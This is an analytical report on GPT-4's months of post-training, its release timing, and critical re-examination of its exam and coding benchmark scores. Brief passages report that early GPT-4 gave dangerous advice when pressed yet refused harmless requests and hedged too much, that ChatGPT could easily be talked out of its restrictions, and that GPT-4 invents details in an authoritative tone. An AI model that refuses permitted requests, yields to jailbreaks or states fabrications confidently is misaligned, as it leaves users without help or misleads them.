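OpenAI has given different figures for how long it worked on GPT-4's safety. It gave six months in its announcement of the model, and its product page also said it had spent six months making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned". Ryan Lowe, who co-led the company's alignment team, told Kahn that fine-tuning had taken about six months after pre-training. But an early version of the system card gave eight months. OpenAI later changed this to six and explained in a footnote that some of the safety work, such as tests of earlier checkpoints, had begun before then.

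The footnote probably explains the difference. Six months before the release was mid-September 2022, and eight months before was mid-July, when the model was still training. Counting only the work on the finished base model gives six or seven months, while including safety tests of earlier checkpoints can give eight. OpenAI also wrote that it had been working on the model and its release plan since early August, which gives a little over seven.

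These figures do not show how long safety concerns delayed the release, because much of the same work is also needed to make a model useful. OpenAI had to train GPT-4 to answer questions whether or not it also wanted the model to refuse dangerous ones, and the outside testers could work during this training.

### What the months added

Post-training barely raised GPT-4's scores on multiple-choice exams. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the post-trained model 74.0 per cent, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that RLHF does not improve exam results and, "without active effort", makes them worse.

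At least one of the published exam scores was also several months old. The biology olympiad result, which put GPT-4 among the very best participants, came from a model snapshot dated 16 December 2022. OpenAI therefore had a model with that score 16 days after it launched ChatGPT and 88 days before it released GPT-4.

But the exam average covers only one kind of ability. OpenAI noted that the base model needs carefully written prompts before it will treat an exam question as something to answer, so its 73.7 per cent is what skilled testers could get out of it. An ordinary user would have got much less. Multiple-choice questions also don't test work with long documents or tasks with many steps, and OpenAI believed the final version was better at these than the versions ARC had tried.

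The gains were large on questions that have a popular but false answer. OpenAI reports that its measures against false statements raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from about 30 per cent for an earlier version to about 60 per cent. A base model continues text in a likely way, and a widespread error is often a likely continuation. Post-training can teach the model to prefer the true answer without teaching it the fact. This may be why the TruthfulQA score doubled during these months while the exam average stayed where it was.

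OpenAI used GPT-4 itself for part of this training. To reduce invented details in answers about a given text, it had GPT-4 write an answer, list whatever was made up in it, and rewrite the answer without those parts. GPT-4 then checked the new version for invented details. If it found any, OpenAI repeated the cycle, up to five times. When GPT-4 found none, OpenAI added the original and rewritten answers as a pair to the reward model's training data.

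OpenAI trained refusals in a similar way. GPT-4-early gave dangerous advice to people who pressed it, but could also refuse harmless requests and hedge too much. Rewarding more refusals would have made it even more overcautious, so OpenAI gave a copy of GPT-4 written rules for sorting replies into types, such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, a reply with forbidden content and a harmless answer. During training, OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing requests known to be harmful and for answering requests known to be safe. It also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into very similar permitted ones, so that GPT-4 would learn to tell them apart.

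The published results of this work mostly compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5:

| Measure | GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| Responses to requests for disallowed content | 82% less often |
| Handling of sensitive requests according to OpenAI's rules | 29% more often |
| Toxic text on a test of 100,000 sentence fragments | 0.73% of the time, against 6.48% |
| Avoiding false statements about the world | 19 percentage points better |
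| Avoiding invented details about a given text | 29 percentage points better |

These differences reflect GPT-4's better base model as well as the seven months of work after training. Isolating the effect of post-training would require running the same tests on GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch. OpenAI wrote that the launch version was much safer than the early one, but it supported this mainly with selected pairs of answers from the two versions.

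Post-training also made the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to its answers less reliable. OpenAI found that the base model was well calibrated, which means that when it gave an answer a probability of, say, 80 per cent, the answer was right about 80 per cent of the time.

Meanwhile, GPT-3.5 was improving too. In OpenAI's blind comparison, people preferred GPT-4's answers to those of the older GPT-3.5 on 70.2 per cent of prompts, but to those of the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 61.1 per cent. Better tuning of GPT-3.5 therefore closed a good part of the gap that people could notice on everyday prompts.

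### Could GPT-4 have come out in 2022?

People who follow OpenAI disagree about whether the company held back a finished product or needed the time to finish it. The case for an earlier release is that early versions of GPT-4 impressed Gates in September and testers were using them productively in the autumn. OpenAI also released ChatGPT even though users could easily talk it out of its restrictions and it often stuck to a mistake after someone had pointed it out. OpenAI could probably have tuned GPT-4 to that standard by the end of November 2022, because it was using much the same methods on both models.

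Microsoft's Bing chatbot is the most visible evidence against the view that a well-behaved GPT-4 had been ready for months. In February 2023, about half a year after pre-training ended, the chatbot was running on a version of GPT-4 and still behaving erratically. This evidence is not conclusive, because Microsoft had adapted the model for search, and OpenAI's own version may have been steadier by then.

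GPT-4 may also have needed better tuning than ChatGPT, because the level of error that OpenAI tolerated in ChatGPT could have done more harm in a more capable model. OpenAI warned that GPT-4 still made things up, often more convincingly than earlier models, with an authoritative tone and accurate detail around the error. Users are also less likely to check a model that has been right many times before.

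Some of the improvements also depended on ChatGPT. OpenAI collected answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false and used them to train GPT-4's reward model. Lowe also told Kahn that some of the feedback behind GPT-4 came from ChatGPT's users. This data did not exist before 30 November 2022. A GPT-4 released that autumn would have lacked it and would probably have made more false statements than the version released in March.

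Computing capacity, a separate issue from safety, may also have limited an earlier release. Even in March 2023, OpenAI expected to be "severely capacity constrained". It capped paying ChatGPT subscribers' use of GPT-4 and put developers on a waiting list. OpenAI published nothing about its capacity in late 2022, but it seems unlikely that it could have offered GPT-4 free to everyone who tried ChatGPT that winter.

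On this evidence, OpenAI could have offered a limited and less reliable GPT-4 by the end of 2022. It would have done about as well on multiple-choice exams as the model released in March 2023, but much worse on truthfulness and refusals. Someone who measures the jump by exam scores can therefore date it to 2022, but March 2023 is a fairer date for the product people used.

The public knew little about GPT-4 during this period. Kahn reports that people in the field had known for at least a year that OpenAI was working on something called GPT-4, but could only speculate wildly about what it would be. In January 2023, about five months after pre-training ended, Altman said people who expected a human-level system were "begging to be disappointed and they will be". This was a fair response to the wildest rumours, but it gave no hint of the results OpenAI already had.

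### Training dates and release dates

The model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, so the gap between its training and GPT-4's was longer than the 104 days between their launches.

| Event | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | early 2022 | August 2022 | about five to eight months |
| First release to developers | 15 March 2022 (text-davinci-002) | 14 March 2023 | 364 days |
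| First public chatbot | 30 November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 7 February 2023 (Bing, unnamed) | 69 days |
| First public chatbot under OpenAI's own name | 30 November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 14 March 2023 | 104 days |

GPT-4 seemed to follow GPT-3.5 so quickly because OpenAI had been slow to put GPT-3.5 into a chatbot. The time between two releases equals the time between the ends of the two training runs, plus the second model's delay before release, minus the first model's delay. If GPT-3.5 finished training in mid-February 2022 and GPT-4 in mid-August, six months later, then the delay was nine and a half months for GPT-3.5, which was released in ChatGPT, and seven months for GPT-4. Six plus seven minus nine and a half leaves three and a half months between the releases, or about 104 days.

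Developers, however, had been able to use text-davinci-002 since March 2022, so for them the releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were further apart than the two training runs.

The release dates only partly explain why GPT-4 looked sudden. On Epoch AI's rough estimates, the steps from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 were about equally large in training compute. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, so the first step took at least 19 months, while the second took five to eight months. If the estimates are even roughly right, OpenAI's training compute grew faster in 2022, and the late launch of ChatGPT made the growth look faster still.

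If GPT-4's training run lasted 90 to 100 days, as a leak claimed, it began between late April and early June 2022. OpenAI would have started it within three months of releasing text-davinci-002, and half a year before most people had heard of GPT-3.5.

### What forecasters expected the release to do

Before the release, OpenAI also studied how GPT-4 might affect its competitors. It was worried about what it called acceleration risk, the danger that a release would start a race in which companies lower their safety standards, copy one another's bad habits and develop powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this as one reason it spent six months on safety work before the launch.

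OpenAI hired forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changing the launch's timing, its publicity and the way access was sold would affect concrete signs of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that delaying the launch by a further six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

OpenAI doubted that a quiet launch would help much, because it had learned from recent releases that keeping publicity modest has limited effect when anyone can easily try a new ability. ChatGPT, which it had launched quietly, fits that description. OpenAI gave no reason for deciding against the longer delay. It also did not say when the forecasters made their predictions, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had already delayed the release to March on their advice.

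OpenAI also did not say how large the predicted effect was. Its description would fit a delay that slowed competitors by two weeks or by a year. OpenAI called the method experimental and did not publish how many forecasters it used or which signs it asked them about. In a separate study of international effects, it concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by raising demand for competing products there.

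Delaying the release by another six months would have moved it to the middle of September 2023, 288 days after ChatGPT. The step from GPT-3.5 would have looked less abrupt to the public, because the same gain would have taken almost three times as long to arrive. But OpenAI would have known about the model for more than a year before everyone else could test it.

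## The professional and academic exams

OpenAI introduced GPT-4 to the public largely by presenting its scores on exams written for people. The GPT-4 technical report lists 34 results, from the bar exam to three tests of wine knowledge for sommeliers. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on 26 of them, the same on seven and lower on one.

### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI used recent official papers that were publicly available, or practice exams from study books that it bought. It did no special training for them. For most multiple-choice sections it obtained two exams, tried out its prompts and settings on one, and then ran the other once for the score. This kept staff from adjusting the method until the score on the real test went up. For the biology olympiad and a self-assessment exam for doctors it had no second paper, so it used its best guess from working on AP Biology. (AP, or Advanced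 Placement, exams have grades from 1 to 5.)

Each multiple-choice prompt began with several questions from a similar exam, along with their answers and explanations. The model wrote an explanation for the new question before giving the letter of its answer. For GPT-3.5, OpenAI asked for the letter in a separate step, while in most GPT-4 runs it took the letter directly from the explanation. OpenAI attributed the inconsistency to mismatched code and believed it made little difference.

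The models answered each written question only once, because human grading is slow. For exams where writing quality counts, such as AP English and AP US History, one or two paid contractors with experience of such essays graded the answers. OpenAI graded the other written answers on their technical content, using official guidelines. With so few attempts and graders, a difference of one grade could easily be due to chance.

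OpenAI then combined the parts into an overall score, using the closest public approximation of each exam's official method. It compared that score with the latest published distribution of human scores to get a percentile, the share of candidates who did worse.

GPT-3.5 was at a disadvantage because it could not process images. When a multiple-choice question contained a picture, OpenAI gave the model a meaningless file name instead. In AP Statistics, a common failure was to reply that the question could not be answered without the graph. OpenAI therefore also ran GPT-4 without images for a fairer comparison. For GPT-3.5, OpenAI used what it called "a standard ChatGPT snapshot", without giving a date, so the exams compare GPT-4 with a ChatGPT model, not with text-davinci-002.

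### Where GPT-4 gained and where it did not

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 without images | GPT-4 with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 | 298 |
| AP Calculus BC (1–5) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| US biology olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43 | 87 | 87 |
| LSAT, for law school admission (120–180) | 149 | 161 | 163 |
| GRE Quantitative, for graduate school (130–170) | 147 | 157 | 163 |
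| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 53% | 75% | 75% |
| SAT Reading and Writing, for university admission (200–800) | 670 | 710 | 710 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Language (1–5) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AP English Literature (1–5) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 36 | 30 |

More than a third of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 on GRE Quantitative came from being able to use the images. OpenAI calculated scores on this exam by multiplying the share of correct answers by 40 and adding 130. The reported scores therefore correspond to 42.5 per cent correct for GPT-3.5, 67.5 per cent for GPT-4 without images, and 82.5 per cent for GPT-4 with images.

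The seven unchanged results have different explanations. GPT-3.5 already had the top grade of 5 in AP Art History, AP Environmental Science and AP Psychology, so GPT-4 could not score higher. Both models got a 4 in AP World History. GPT-4 also had room to improve in GRE Writing and the two AP English exams, but did no better. The essay format alone does not explain this, because GPT-4 earned 95 per cent of the marks on the written part of AP US History but only 39 per cent on the written part of AP English Literature.

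On the AMC 10, GPT-4 with images answered five of 25 questions correctly, which is the average result of guessing among five options. On the AMC 12, meant for older pupils, it answered ten of 25 correctly. The better result on the harder contest is odd, and suggests that luck has a large effect on scores in a test of 25 questions.

Post-training hardly changed GPT-4's average on the multiple-choice parts, so these gains come mainly from a better base model.

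### Had GPT-4 seen the questions before?

A model trained on an exam question may recall the answer instead of working it out. To check for this contamination, OpenAI stripped the spaces and symbols from the exams and the training text. It then searched the training text for three random 50-character stretches of each question and counted the question as contaminated if any of them appeared. It scored each exam with and without the contaminated questions and reported the lower score.

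The share of contaminated questions was zero for the bar exam, 3 per cent for AP Calculus and the biology olympiad, 39 per cent for the LSAT and 100 per cent for GRE Writing. OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect. On the LSAT, GPT-4 answered 84 per cent of the clean questions correctly and 64 per cent of the contaminated ones, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Leaving out the contaminated questions lowered GPT-4's score most in the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, from 73 to 60 per cent, but only ten of the 55 questions were clean.

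Many of these matches may be false alarms. Exams often quote novels, articles and historical documents, which can be in a model's training data even if the exam is not. OpenAI's search flagged all three written questions from the 2022 AP English Literature exam, although most of GPT-4's training text dates from before the end of September 2021. The search also excluded the answers, so a match does not mean that the solution was in the training data.

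The search could also miss copies. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post on AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the method "superficial and sloppy". They argue that it would not detect a question that reappears with different names and numbers, and that methods that compare texts by similarity are more reliable.

How much this matters depends on the amount of editing. Suppose the training text contains a copy of a 400-character question with one five-letter name in the middle changed. A random stretch of 50 characters overlaps the name about 15 per cent of the time. All three stretches overlap it less than once in 200 cases, so the search would almost certainly find the copy. But if there is a change every 40 characters, every stretch of 50 contains a change and the search finds nothing.

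OpenAI published these figures only for GPT-4. Both models' training text ended at about the same time, in autumn 2021, so the same older exams could have been in both sets. But GPT-4 was larger and trained on more data, and larger models tend to memorise more, so some of its lead could come from better recall of those exams. This is a weak explanation for the largest gains, because the bar exam, AP Calculus and the olympiad had almost no detected contamination.

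### The bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, has two six-hour halves worth 200 points each. One half has 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other has six essays and two practical writing tasks.

OpenAI left the testing on this exam to the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito and two co-authors from Casetext, a legal AI company with an interest in the outcome. Katz and Bommarito had already tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice half in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022). Across 107 sample exams with different prompts and settings, GPT-3.5 did much better than chance and reached the average passing rate in evidence and torts (the law of civil wrongs), but overall it trailed human candidates by about 17 per cent. Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning* reports that Katz thought at the time it was quite possible that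 a model would pass this half within 18 months. GPT-4 had already finished pre-training when he made that prediction, and OpenAI released its result about three months later.

In *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2023) tested a preliminary version of GPT-4 on the entire bar exam without giving it solved examples. They report that it scored 26 per cent higher than ChatGPT on the multiple-choice questions and outscored human candidates in five of seven subjects. Its written answers averaged 4.2 out of 6. According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, its combined score was 297, above the 273 required in Arizona, a state with a high pass mark. OpenAI gives the score as 298.

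OpenAI's claim that GPT-4's bar exam score put it in the top tenth of candidates has much weaker support. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source. Martínez (*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, 2024) found a possible origin in a footnote to Katz and colleagues' draft. The footnote refers to a percentile chart from a recent exam, without naming it. The best-known charts of this kind come from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 places a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

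February is an unusual month for the bar exam, because most of the candidates have already failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 people were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score on the Illinois charts is about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups:

| Comparison group | GPT-3.5, whole exam | GPT-4, whole exam | GPT-4, multiple choice | GPT-4, written half |
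|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 2nd | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 1st | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 0th | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. For the other two, Martínez had to estimate the distribution of scores. He assumed a bell curve around an average of 287.6 for first-time candidates, which is double their official average on the multiple-choice half. He then worked out the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

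standard deviation = (pass mark − average) ÷ z

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve where the area below it equals the share of candidates who failed. His results imply a standard deviation of roughly 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations, above the average, which is better than 62 per cent of first-time candidates.

For the last row, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. About 31 per cent of first-time candidates score below 270 and another 31 per cent between 270 and 298. GPT-4 therefore did better than 31 of the 69 per cent who passed, which is 45 per cent of them. (His abstract gives 48 per cent, the figure in his conversion table for a score of 300.)

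Martínez also checked the score itself by running the multiple-choice half 50 times, with two prompts and five randomness settings. GPT-4 got 75.6 per cent right on average, compared with 75.7 per cent in Katz and colleagues' own trials. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) repeats the criticism that Katz and colleagues presented only GPT-4's best performances, but the close match suggests that this made little difference to the multiple-choice score. The paper also points out that outsiders cannot verify the claim that the exam was absent from GPT-4's training data.

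GPT-4's reported score on the written half is less certain. Martínez questions it, having found several problems with the grading. One problem, according to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, is that Katz and colleagues did not use the real exam's standard grading rubrics. If official graders had scored this half at 130 instead of 140, GPT-4's total would have been 288, almost exactly the average for first-time candidates.

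GPT-4 would probably have passed the bar exam even if its written answers had been graded strictly. It scored 158 on the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 115 on the written half to reach Arizona's passing score of 273. About 95 per cent of first-time candidates score above 115 on the written half.

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that, in response to the criticism, Katz and Bommarito stood by their conclusions and the 90th percentile, but planned to correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final paper. Their draft had focused on the overall score, not the percentile. The final version, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues' *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024), repeats the 26 per cent gain over ChatGPT in its abstract.

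Martínez's correction mostly affects the comparison with people. It moves GPT-4 from the top tenth to around the middle, while GPT-3.5 stays at the bottom in every group. Martínez himself calls the difference between the two models "clearly an impressive leap". The 85-point gap between their scores is the same whichever human candidates they are compared with, though the part that comes from the essays depends on the grading.

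### Medical exams

Researchers without ties to OpenAI found similarly large gains in medicine. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) tested both models on the 2021 edition of an exam that American plastic surgeons take during training. The share of correct answers rose from 51 to 78 per cent. Among 1,255 trainee surgeons, GPT-3.5 would have ranked at the 3rd percentile and GPT-4 at the 97th. The gain varied by subject, from six percentage points on surgery of the skull and face to 37 on the hand and lower limbs.

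*GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) reports a much broader test. Doctors and dentists in Poland take these exams to qualify as specialists. Each exam has 120 questions with five options and a pass mark of 60 per cent. Of the 297 exams, gpt-3.5-turbo passed none, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 184, and a January 2024 version passed 222. The June version failed every exam in several specialties, mostly dental ones. The pass counts don't show how far below 60 per cent GPT-3.5 scored, but with so many exams, GPT-4's lead is unlikely to be due to one favourable exam.

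Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI tested GPT-4 on questions from the American medical licensing exam. According to AI Snake Oil, the questions were behind a paywall, so they were less likely to be in the model's training data. This addresses the worry about memorisation better than OpenAI's substring search, but the researchers had ties to OpenAI. They acknowledged that doing well on an exam is different from being useful in a clinic, and they did not test GPT-4 in real medical work.

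### An economics midterm

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* that he had given ChatGPT an exam from his labour economics course at George Mason University. He had expected a C−, but it scored 31 out of 100. Caplan then bet the writer Matthew Barnett that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by January 2029.

About three months later, Caplan published GPT-4's result on the same exam in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He admitted with "no small dismay" that it scored 73, an A, and would have been fourth in the class.

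| Question | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power cuts and the demand for labour | 4/10 | 6/10 |
| Krugman on productivity and jobs | 2/10 | 10/10 |
| Licences for car mechanics | 0/10 | 3/10 |
| Landsburg on immigration | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| Reasons to stay in education | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| Intelligence and the returns to college | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage | 6/20 | 17/20 |
| Immigration and comparative advantage | 7/20 | 15/20 |

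The first six questions each ask whether a claim is true or false and require an explanation. ChatGPT chose correctly on two and GPT-4 on four. GPT-4 still failed to apply basic supply and demand to the question about mechanics. Licensing reduces the number of mechanics without reducing demand for them, so their wages must rise. Nearly half of GPT-4's gain over ChatGPT came from the two longer answers at the end.

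Caplan knew which answers came from an AI when he graded them. This is a weakness, but he had publicly bet against AI, so any bias would more likely have hurt GPT-4 than helped it. His January post contained the questions with model answers, and he wondered whether GPT-4 had trained on it, but friends assured him it had not.

To test whether memorisation explained GPT-4's A, Caplan gave it the midterm of a new course, for which no earlier exams existed. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), he reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but he did not report a score for GPT-3.5 on the new exam, so only the first midterm measures the step between the models.

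Another economist, a professor at the University of Rochester, reached a less favourable verdict in The Big Questions' *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, which used questions from recent final exams in a second-year course. Success on one lecturer's exam therefore does not show that GPT-4 had mastered undergraduate economics.

### What an exam measures in a model

Narayanan and Kapoor consider contamination the smaller problem. AI Snake Oil argues that even an exam free of contamination would reveal little about how well a model will do professional work. Because its training text is so large, a model has seen many questions similar to a new exam question, and it can often answer by adapting a familiar pattern where a person would have to reason at greater length. Passing the exam is evidence that a person has reasoning skills that will also be useful at work, but it may not be evidence of those skills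 in a model, which could pass by other means.

Professional exams also emphasise knowledge of the subject, because practical skills are harder to test in a standard format. Language models are best at knowledge, so the exams are likely to make the models look more capable than they are. Martínez adds that people sit the bar exam without books, whereas a model has absorbed much of its training text and in effect takes an open-book exam. The questions also cover general legal principles, not the law of any particular state, which a practising lawyer has to know.

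*Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, likewise finds that passing the bar exam gives "limited insights" into real legal problems. It still calls GPT-4's performance "unquestionably impressive", because part of the exam requires writing memos about complicated legal situations.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that GPT-4 was as good as a lawyer in the 90th percentile, or even the 45th. They matter less to the comparison between the two models, because GPT-3.5 took the same exams with the same kinds of advantage, including training on a great deal of text, and still failed the bar exam. GPT-4 was better in some way, whether in its knowledge, its reasoning or its ability to adapt familiar patterns.

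The exam scores don't show which of these improved most, which matters for how far the gain carries over to other work. If GPT-4 mainly knew more facts, the gap should be large on exams and smaller in jobs that depend on judgement or new information. One small piece of evidence suggests that more than recall improved. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had found that ChatGPT could solve a question from a business exam but failed when she changed details that would not have confused a person. A reader of AI Snake Oil tried her prompt on GPT-4 and reported that it answered correctly every time. But this was an informal trial of a single question, and GPT-4 could have improved on that question without becoming more robust in general.

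New exams, graded alongside those of real students, avoid some of the problems with OpenAI's tests. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that professors at the University of Maryland had given law school finals to GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, and graded it on a curve with their students. Its answers would have earned grades from B+ to D. These grades are closer to Martínez's assessment of GPT-4 than to the top tenth that OpenAI claimed. A law school final is still an exam, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor would rather researchers studied professionals who use these models in their daily work.

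## The coding tests

A computer can run a program and check its output, so coding tests avoid the disputes over grading that surround the bar exam essays. OpenAI published results for both models on three of them:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LeetCode, easy | 12 of 41 (29%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| LeetCode, medium | 8 of 80 (10%) | 21 of 80 (26%) |
| LeetCode, hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 (7%) |
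| Codeforces rating | 260 | 392 |

LeetCode is a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Solving a problem means writing one short program that produces the right output for a range of inputs. GPT-3.5 solved 20 of the 166 problems and GPT-4 solved 55. More than half of the 35 extra solutions were to easy problems. GPT-4 solved three hard problems and GPT-3.5 solved none, but this is weak evidence of a gain on hard problems, because if each success had been equally likely to go to either model, GPT-4 would have got all three about one time in eight.

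### HumanEval and its missing tests

HumanEval has 164 hand-written problems. For each one, the model receives the opening line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. The answer counts as correct only if it passes every one of a set of hidden tests. The usual score, which *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) sets out, is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct:

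pass@k = average over all problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of answers the model writes for a problem, c is how many are correct, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k picks are wrong. If three of ten answers are correct, pass@1 is 30 per cent but pass@5 is 92 per cent, so a score means little without its k. OpenAI's figures appear to be pass@1.

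HumanEval's weak point is its hidden tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found that it has fewer than ten tests per problem on average, and that many wrong programs pass them all. In one problem, the function has to return the elements two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program passed every test even though it sorted the elements and then wrongly converted them into a set, a Python structure that does not keep their order.

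Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus to catch such errors. It gives ChatGPT the correct solution to a problem and prompts it for about 30 inputs that might expose mistakes. EvalPlus then makes small changes to these inputs, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about 1,000 more. It discards inputs the problem does not allow, runs the program being tested and the correct solution on the rest, and compares the outputs. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem.

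Liu and colleagues found that 18 of HumanEval's own solutions were also faulty. Ten had wrong logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One was supposed to check whether a date is valid, but a missing pair of brackets made it reject 31 December.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, OpenAI's figures | 48.1% | 67.0% | 18.9 |
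| HumanEval, Liu and colleagues' figures | 73.2% | 88.4% | 15.2 |
| HumanEval+, Liu and colleagues' figures | 63.4% | 76.2% | 12.8 |

With the extra tests, GPT-4 solved 20 fewer problems and ChatGPT solved 16 fewer. GPT-4's lead shrank from 25 problems to 21, so most of it was real. Two free models built on Meta's Code Llama had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests but overtook it on HumanEval+. Neither came close to GPT-4.

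More surprisingly, in the first two rows, ChatGPT scored higher when Liu and colleagues tested it than GPT-4 did when OpenAI tested it. One likely reason is that OpenAI ran HumanEval on the GPT-4 base model, whereas Liu and colleagues used the post-trained model that customers could buy. If so, post-training helped much more with programming than with multiple-choice exams, where it barely changed the average. Differences in prompts and model versions may also have contributed, so scores are not comparable across rows.

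Liu and colleagues also gave ChatGPT ten tries per problem. It solved 88.6 per cent of HumanEval, about the same as GPT-4 with one try, and 82.1 per cent of HumanEval+, more than GPT-4's 76.2. ChatGPT could therefore write correct solutions to most of the problems that GPT-4 solved, but less reliably. That is still a large practical difference, because a user without hidden tests has to work out which of the ten programs is right. Part of that work can be automated. An earlier system listed in OpenAI's table used tests written by GPT-3.5 to choose among the model's answers, and it scored 65.8 per cent on HumanEval.

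### What a Codeforces rating of 392 means

Codeforces is a website that holds programming contests and rates contestants with a version of the Elo system from chess. A contestant's rating predicts how well they will do against others. It rises when they do better than predicted and falls when they do worse.

OpenAI tested each model on ten recent contests of about six problems each and allowed ten attempts per problem. For each contest, it repeatedly adjusted the model's rating until the rating stopped changing, as if the model had taken the contest many times with the same result. OpenAI simulated each contest 100 times and averaged the final ratings across all ten contests.

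In about half of the simulations, the model solved nothing. Every rating predicts a better result than that, so the repeated adjustments take the rating down to zero. The published average therefore combines zeros with much higher numbers. If exactly half of GPT-4's simulations ended at zero, the others must have averaged 784, so its published average of 392 was not a typical rating.

The gap between the models is just as hard to interpret. Suppose both models average 780 in the simulations in which they solve at least one problem. If GPT-3.5 solves nothing in two thirds of its simulations and GPT-4 solves nothing in half, their ratings are 260 and 390, almost exactly OpenAI's figures. The whole difference would then come from how often each model solves at least one problem, usually the easiest. But GPT-4 may also have done better when it did solve something, since its best result in a single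 contest corresponded to a rating of about 1300, compared with about 1000 for GPT-3.5.

In an ordinary Elo system, a player with a 132-point lead should win about 68 per cent of the time, and one with a 300-point lead about 85 per cent. The gap is therefore modest by the averages and considerable by the best contests, but neither measure is reliable, because the averages depend on the zeros and a best result out of ten depends on luck. It is safer to conclude only that both models were very poor competitors. OpenAI placed both below the 5th percentile of contestants, even with ten attempts per problem.

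In December 2024 the Codeforces user raoxj (2024) raised a similar question about a later rating. *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models* asked how to interpret the 2727 claimed for OpenAI's o3, given how little the company had published about the calculation. The rise from 392 to 2727 is far too large to be an artefact, but its exact size has no clear meaning if the two ratings were calculated differently.

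### Old problems and new ones

OpenAI searched GPT-4's training text for test questions and flagged 25 per cent of the HumanEval problems, but leaving these out lowered the model's score only from 67.0 to 65.6 per cent. OpenAI found none of the LeetCode or Codeforces problems in the training text.

Outsiders soon found reason to doubt GPT-4's coding results. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He reported on Twitter that, on some of the easiest Codeforces problems, GPT-4 had solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. If the age of a problem made no difference, the chance of all ten successes falling on the older problems would be less than 1 in 100,000. That year Chris Cundy argued in a post that GPT-4 had memorised the numerical answers to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program.

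He's test was small, but Roberts, Thakur and colleagues followed it up with 8,116 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023). They ran the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo and measured what share of each problem's test cases the programs passed. The models' training data ended in September 2021, which created a natural experiment because both models could have seen the 6,738 older problems and their solutions, but probably not the 1,378 newer ones.

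They also counted how often each problem appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If a model has memorised solutions, it should do better on problems that appear there often, but only if they date from before the cutoff. The results fit this pattern. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the GitHub count raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by 4.5 per cent for older problems, after allowing for difficulty, but had no effect for newer ones.

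This effect is real but modest. If the logarithm is natural, a problem with 1,000 mentions has about 36 per cent higher odds of being solved than a problem with one. That would raise a pass rate of 20 per cent to about 25 per cent. The comparison also can't measure everything a model has memorised, because a problem and its solution may be common on other sites.

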